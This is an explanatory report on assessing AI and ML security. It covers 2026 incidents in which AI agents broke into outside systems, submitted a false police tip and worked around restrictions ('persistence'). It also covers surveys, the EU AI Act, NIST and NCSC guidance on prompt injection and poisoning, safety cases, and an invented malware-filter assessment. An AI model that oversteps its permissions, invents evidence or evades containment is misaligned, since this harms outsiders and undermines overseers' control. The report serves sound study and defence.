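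On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that didn't involve hacking. In one, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) also reports that a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic described most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

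The false tip has a simpler explanation. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. Most people would know without a rule that they shouldn't invent evidence in a murder case. The model's failure to apply that common sense is a property of the trained network, but Anthropic's staff decided to let it use random live websites.

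### Lapses in containment or unforeseen behaviour

Industry critics blame many of these incidents on security lapses by the companies, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* similarly argues, about AISI's tests, that testers can easily set models up to attack and that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves. The organisations' own reports support much of this. Anthropic believes its four hacking incidents, including one it found later, would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

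Poor containment let the agents reach outsiders, but it doesn't explain why some models attacked far more often than others. In AISI's tests, one model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The faulty prompts may have affected some models more than others, but the gap was also large in the replays, where that problem doesn't arise. The difference must therefore come mainly from the models, and so from their training. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and faults in the model's behaviour.

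Researchers had partly foreseen the behaviour. They had known for years that models cheat to raise their scores, and Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same recklessness. The extent and severity surprised AISI. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, at least partly because they didn't cover the conditions that produced it. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

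A publicity stunt is a poor explanation for the incidents, though some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew whose agents were involved, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Companies do choose how to present such news, and in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb called Anthropic's July disclosure an unimpressive marketing move.

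The two views lead to different work for an assessor. Engineers can improve and check isolation without understanding the network. But many customers buy agents to act on live systems, where isolation has to be looser. The assessor then has to find out how the model behaves when it gets stuck, with the instructions and safeguards the customer will use.

### From cases to rates

Adding up known incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because many are discovered late or by chance. The table lists six incidents from 2026, with dates from the companies, AISI and the Associated Press.

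| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside review |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | Google confirmed it on 18 September after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
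| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic found it on 28 September |
| Mythos 5 targets real developers in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July |

The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, even though Anthropic had run the test itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Philadelphia police learned of it only on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable. Failures on a customer's computer could be even harder to find, because the developer may keep no record of them.

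Systematic searches help, but they can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January incident because it left out some tests with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no further case as severe as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million would be a misleading estimate of how often such cases occur, because many of those records come from tasks that gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The scan also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an initial filter had flagged.

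AISI's result looks more like a rate, because it includes the runs in which Mythos 5 didn't overstep. The model overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. We therefore can't rely on the range of about 10 to 36 per cent that independent runs would give for the true rate under those conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

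One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a failure can't happen. A detailed timeline can also show where someone could have stopped the failure, as the missed warnings in May do for the Hugging Face break-in. To estimate how often a failure occurs, an assessor also needs to know how many times the system could have failed and what share of the failures anyone noticed. The companies' incident reports give neither number for agents in ordinary use.

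## What practitioners report and what rules require

Surveys can reach organisations that have never disclosed an attack, so they fill some of the gaps in incident reports. They show what the people who build and protect machine-learning systems believe about threats, and what those people have done in response.

### Surveys of practitioners

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for Microsoft. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools, 22 lacked the right ones to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently by mistake.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning,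 and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

The interviewers also asked which attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose model theft, two chose adversarial examples and none chose a supply chain attack. The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one attack, so at least one count is wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from its users in 2016. They also note that none of the organisations made physical products such as cars or drones, which may explain the low concern about altered road signs and similar attacks.

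Many security analysts in the study assumed that machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected them. A library that does all its arithmetic correctly can still produce a network that an attacker can fool, because the weakness is in the learned parameters.

Kathrin Grosse led a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which asked 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced and those they feared. Organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to be targeted. The paper also cites 15 earlier interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks outside research. In a 2024 paper, Grosse and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with the systems of 271 practitioners. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers seldom get.

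The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), starts from the hypothesis that people's concern about these attacks depends on their background in security, machine learning and privacy. It also examines whether practitioners learn about attacks from hacking contests, and whether time, money and ethics affect which defences they adopt. If concern depends on background, a survey of security specialists will find more concern than a survey of data scientists, even if both groups face the same threats.

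Surveys are good evidence that many organisations lack staff, knowledge or tools, but poor evidence of how often attacks happen. Kumar and colleagues didn't choose their organisations at random, and even if they had, 22 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 69 to 97 per cent. A bigger problem is that victims can't report an attack they haven't noticed. Suppose attackers have poisoned the models of one organisation in ten, and one victim in fifty has noticed. A random survey of 139 organisations would then have about a three in four chance of containing no reports of poisoning.

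### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Suppliers must state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to state a level of robustness.

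The article also requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Some of these duties depend on tests that don't exist. The second paragraph partly acknowledges this by requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

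| Requirement | What an assessor can examine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Tests on data from the intended setting | Little, if the data match real use |
| Appropriate robustness | Attacks, stress tests and, for small networks, certificates | An agreed measure and a pass mark |
| Measures against poisoning | Data records, filters and backdoor scans | A test that can show a dataset or model is clean |
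| Consistent performance | Repeated tests after every update | A way to predict the effect of an update on untested inputs |

A supplier can still comply, because the article requires appropriate measures, not proof that no attack can succeed. But two competent assessors could disagree about which measures are appropriate, and the article sets no numerical threshold to settle the matter. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the related ones for general-purpose models.

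Missing standards have also delayed the rules. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It cites late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

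Under a grace period, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The recital that explains this doesn't mention retraining. A supplier could argue that retraining a network without changing its architecture leaves the design the same, although the retrained network may behave quite differently on unfamiliar data.

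### NIST and NCSC guidance

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. In it, Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible". They add that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared, because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

Developers can leave a network unchanged and add a detector for adversarial examples, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that detecting these examples is essentially as hard as classifying them correctly. In outline, a developer with enough computation could turn a detector that works for all changes up to a certain size into a classifier that withstands changes half that size. An assessor should therefore be as sceptical of a nearly perfect detector as of a nearly perfectly robust network.

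The taxonomy cites a proof that if a language model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. The proof rests on a simplified model of how prompts work, and finding such a prompt may be very hard. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that adversarial testing is still worthwhile because it can block many attacks and make the rest harder to carry out, but that organisations may need other measures too. They suggest designing applications on the assumption that prompt injection is possible, for example by giving separate models different permissions.

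The taxonomy overstates the threat by describing the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as undetectable in the information-theoretic sense, which would mean that even unlimited computation couldn't find them. The proofs rule out only efficient detection.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a language model to a confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV might make a recruiter's assistant approve the candidate for interview. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable.

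He therefore advises limiting what the model can do. While it processes text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. An assistant that reads emails from the public couldn't open the company's payroll, whatever the emails contained. This is less convenient, because an assistant that reads a supplier's invoice also couldn't pay it without separate approval.

David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task. An assessor can check most of this without measuring the model's resistance to attack,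 because the design assumes that some attacks will succeed.

### Safety cases

None of these documents explains how to combine test results, certificates, data records and outside safeguards into one decision. A safety case is a method for doing this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A reader can then challenge either the evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim.

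Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write them after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

A safety case can also be written without a serious search for dangers. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. This mistake is easier to make with neural networks, because the writer can nearly always find a long list of passed tests. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to reject the case, and should ask which observation would make the developer withdraw the claim that the system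 is safe.

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. In September it published guidelines for making a safety case before training a frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring, measurements of the model's behaviour, and the training tasks and how software grades them. They also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version.

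Mowshowitz thinks the plan would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but would not be a sufficient safety case for a much more capable system. He wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would help an assessor too, because blocked attempts show how often the safeguard is needed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Those attempts are direct evidence for a claim about containment, but a claim about how the model will behave once a customer gives it internet access needs separate evidence.

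OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed that the whole industry have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that perplexity would be one of the common measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it can help decide when a model is capable enough for a limit to apply, but it can't show that anyone can monitor the model. The proposal still needs an agreed test for that.

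### An invented assessment of a malware filter

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to use a neural network to screen email attachments for malware. It receives 100,000 attachments a day, about 100 of them malicious. The EU AI Act probably doesn't class such a filter as high-risk, but Article 15's list of attacks is still a useful checklist. The main claim of the safety case is that malicious attachments will rarely cause serious harm. The supplier offers four smaller claims about the network.

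**The filter detects 99 per cent of malware.** The supplier can support this claim with a test on recent attachments that it kept out of training. In the test, the filter catches 4,950 of 5,000 malicious files and wrongly blocks 100 of 100,000 harmless ones. The sampling error on the detection rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way. In use, about one malicious file would get through each day, and about half the blocked files would be harmless.

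The test contains only malware that somebody has already recognised, but new kinds keep appearing. The assessor therefore also tests the filter on files first seen three months after its training data ended. Detection falls to 94 per cent, so six malicious files a day would get through.

A second check can catch some of the malware that the network misses. The company could open each attachment on an isolated virtual machine and watch what it does. If this check detects 80 per cent of malware and its misses are unrelated to the network's, misses fall from one a day to one every five days. But some files may evade both checks. The assessor runs the second check on the 50 files that the network missed, and it catches only 25, which gives one miss every two days.

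**The filter resists evasion.** The supplier should support this claim with results from attacks by people who know how the filter works. A test team takes 200 malicious files that the filter catches and alters each one up to 1,000 times, checking that the malware still works. The team gets 60 files past the filter. After the filter is trained further, a new round of attacks gets only 20 through.

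Even the better result is only a lower limit on what a patient attacker could achieve. A certificate wouldn't rule out more successful attacks, because it covers only bounded changes to the network's inputs, and an attacker can rewrite the whole program. Attackers may also buy the same filter and practise on it privately, so the company's logs won't record their attempts.

Simple rules outside the neural network help more. The mail server can reject all programs sent as attachments and hold password-protected archives, which the filter can't read. Employees' computers can block unapproved software. These rules also limit the harm from attacks that the test team didn't think of, though they will sometimes block legitimate work.

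**Nobody has tampered with the training data.** The supplier can show where each file came from and who labelled it, and can provide checksums that would reveal later changes. But the supplier also trains its model on files that customers report as harmless, so an attacker could pose as a customer and submit malware with a hidden trigger.

Suppose the supplier accepts a label only when five customers agree, and lets each customer confirm at most 100 files a month. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned files then needs 1,250 confirmations, or 13 accounts for one month. Thirteen accounts is not many, so the supplier also has to check who its customers are. Even with good records, no available test can rule out a backdoor, especially one planted by the supplier's own staff.

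The second check is useful here too, as long as it doesn't learn from the same reports. The company should also log a checksum for every attachment it lets through and keep copies for a few months. If someone later discovers the trigger, investigators can find the files that contained it and the employees who received them.

**A filter can behave differently after an update even if its detection rate stays the same.** The supplier retrains the network every month and reports that the new version also detects 99 per cent of malicious files. The assessor compares the two versions file by file. Each misses 50 of the 5,000 malicious files, but only 10 of those files are the same, so the new version lets through 40 files that the old one caught.

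Testing can't cover every attachment. If the two versions agreed on 100,000 randomly chosen harmless files, the company could still expect up to three changed decisions a day at the 95 per cent upper bound. The assessor must also test the exact file that will run, because suppliers often compress a network by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can prepare a language model that looks harmless until someone compresses it.

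The company can first run the new version alongside the old one without letting it make decisions, then use it for a small share of the mail. The company should log which version handled each attachment and keep the old version ready to restore. Rolling back takes minutes, but it doesn't remove malware that has already reached an employee's computer. Staff would need the logs to find every file that only the new version had allowed.
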